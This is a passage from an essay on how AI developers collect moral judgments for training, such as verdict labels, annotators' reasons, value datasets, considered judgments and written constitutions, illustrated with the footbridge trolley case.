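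Kierans and colleagues draw a related distinction between two tasks for a model, predicting how a given population's judgments would be distributed and deriving a judgment by applying the principles of a given moral theory to the relevant features of the case. A model might succeed at one and fail at the other. In the footbridge case, it would complete the first task by predicting 72 ticks for "wrong", and the second by showing that act utilitarianism permits the shove. Even a valid derivation would not show that utilitarianism is true.

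### Asking for more than a verdict

Developers could use a form to ask Anna for her reasons, but the form might miss some of them. On Machidon and colleagues' commonsense form, annotators tick principles only for acts that they call morally wrong. If Anna ticks "not morally wrong", she isn't asked about harm, so her sense that killing the man counts against the shove isn't recorded. Asking everyone what counts for and against the act would capture it, and would suit Ross's view particularly well.

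Some developers collect values. The Moral Integrity Corpus, the dataset behind *Steerable Pluralism*, links chatbot replies to general rules of conduct and to broad moral concerns. Kierans and colleagues object that people who care about harm can still have very different views about what to do. Anna and someone who opposes the shove could both choose "care", Anna for the sake of the five workmen and her opponent for the sake of the man on the bridge. A developer would learn less about the case from their shared answer than from their verdicts.

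Considered judgments would take much longer to collect, though a developer might reasonably prefer a few thousand of them to a million quick labels. But they would not be a purer record of intuition, since Anna would tick "not wrong" with complete confidence after a week of thinking about the arguments.

Developers can also write principles down. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The earlier version listed standalone principles, whereas the new one explains to the model why it should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In a document like this, developers could include what a two-box form leaves out, such as that killing the man counts heavily against the shove, that saving five lives counts in its favour, and that thoughtful people disagree about how to weigh the two.

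However, the people who write such a document have to rely on their own moral views rather than a count of verdicts. A reader usually can't tell which passages rest on an argument and which on a claim that simply struck the writers as true. If Anna were one of them, she would have to decide whether the fact that the shove still seems wrong to her is a reason to write a rule against it, a question she didn't face when filling in the annotator's form.
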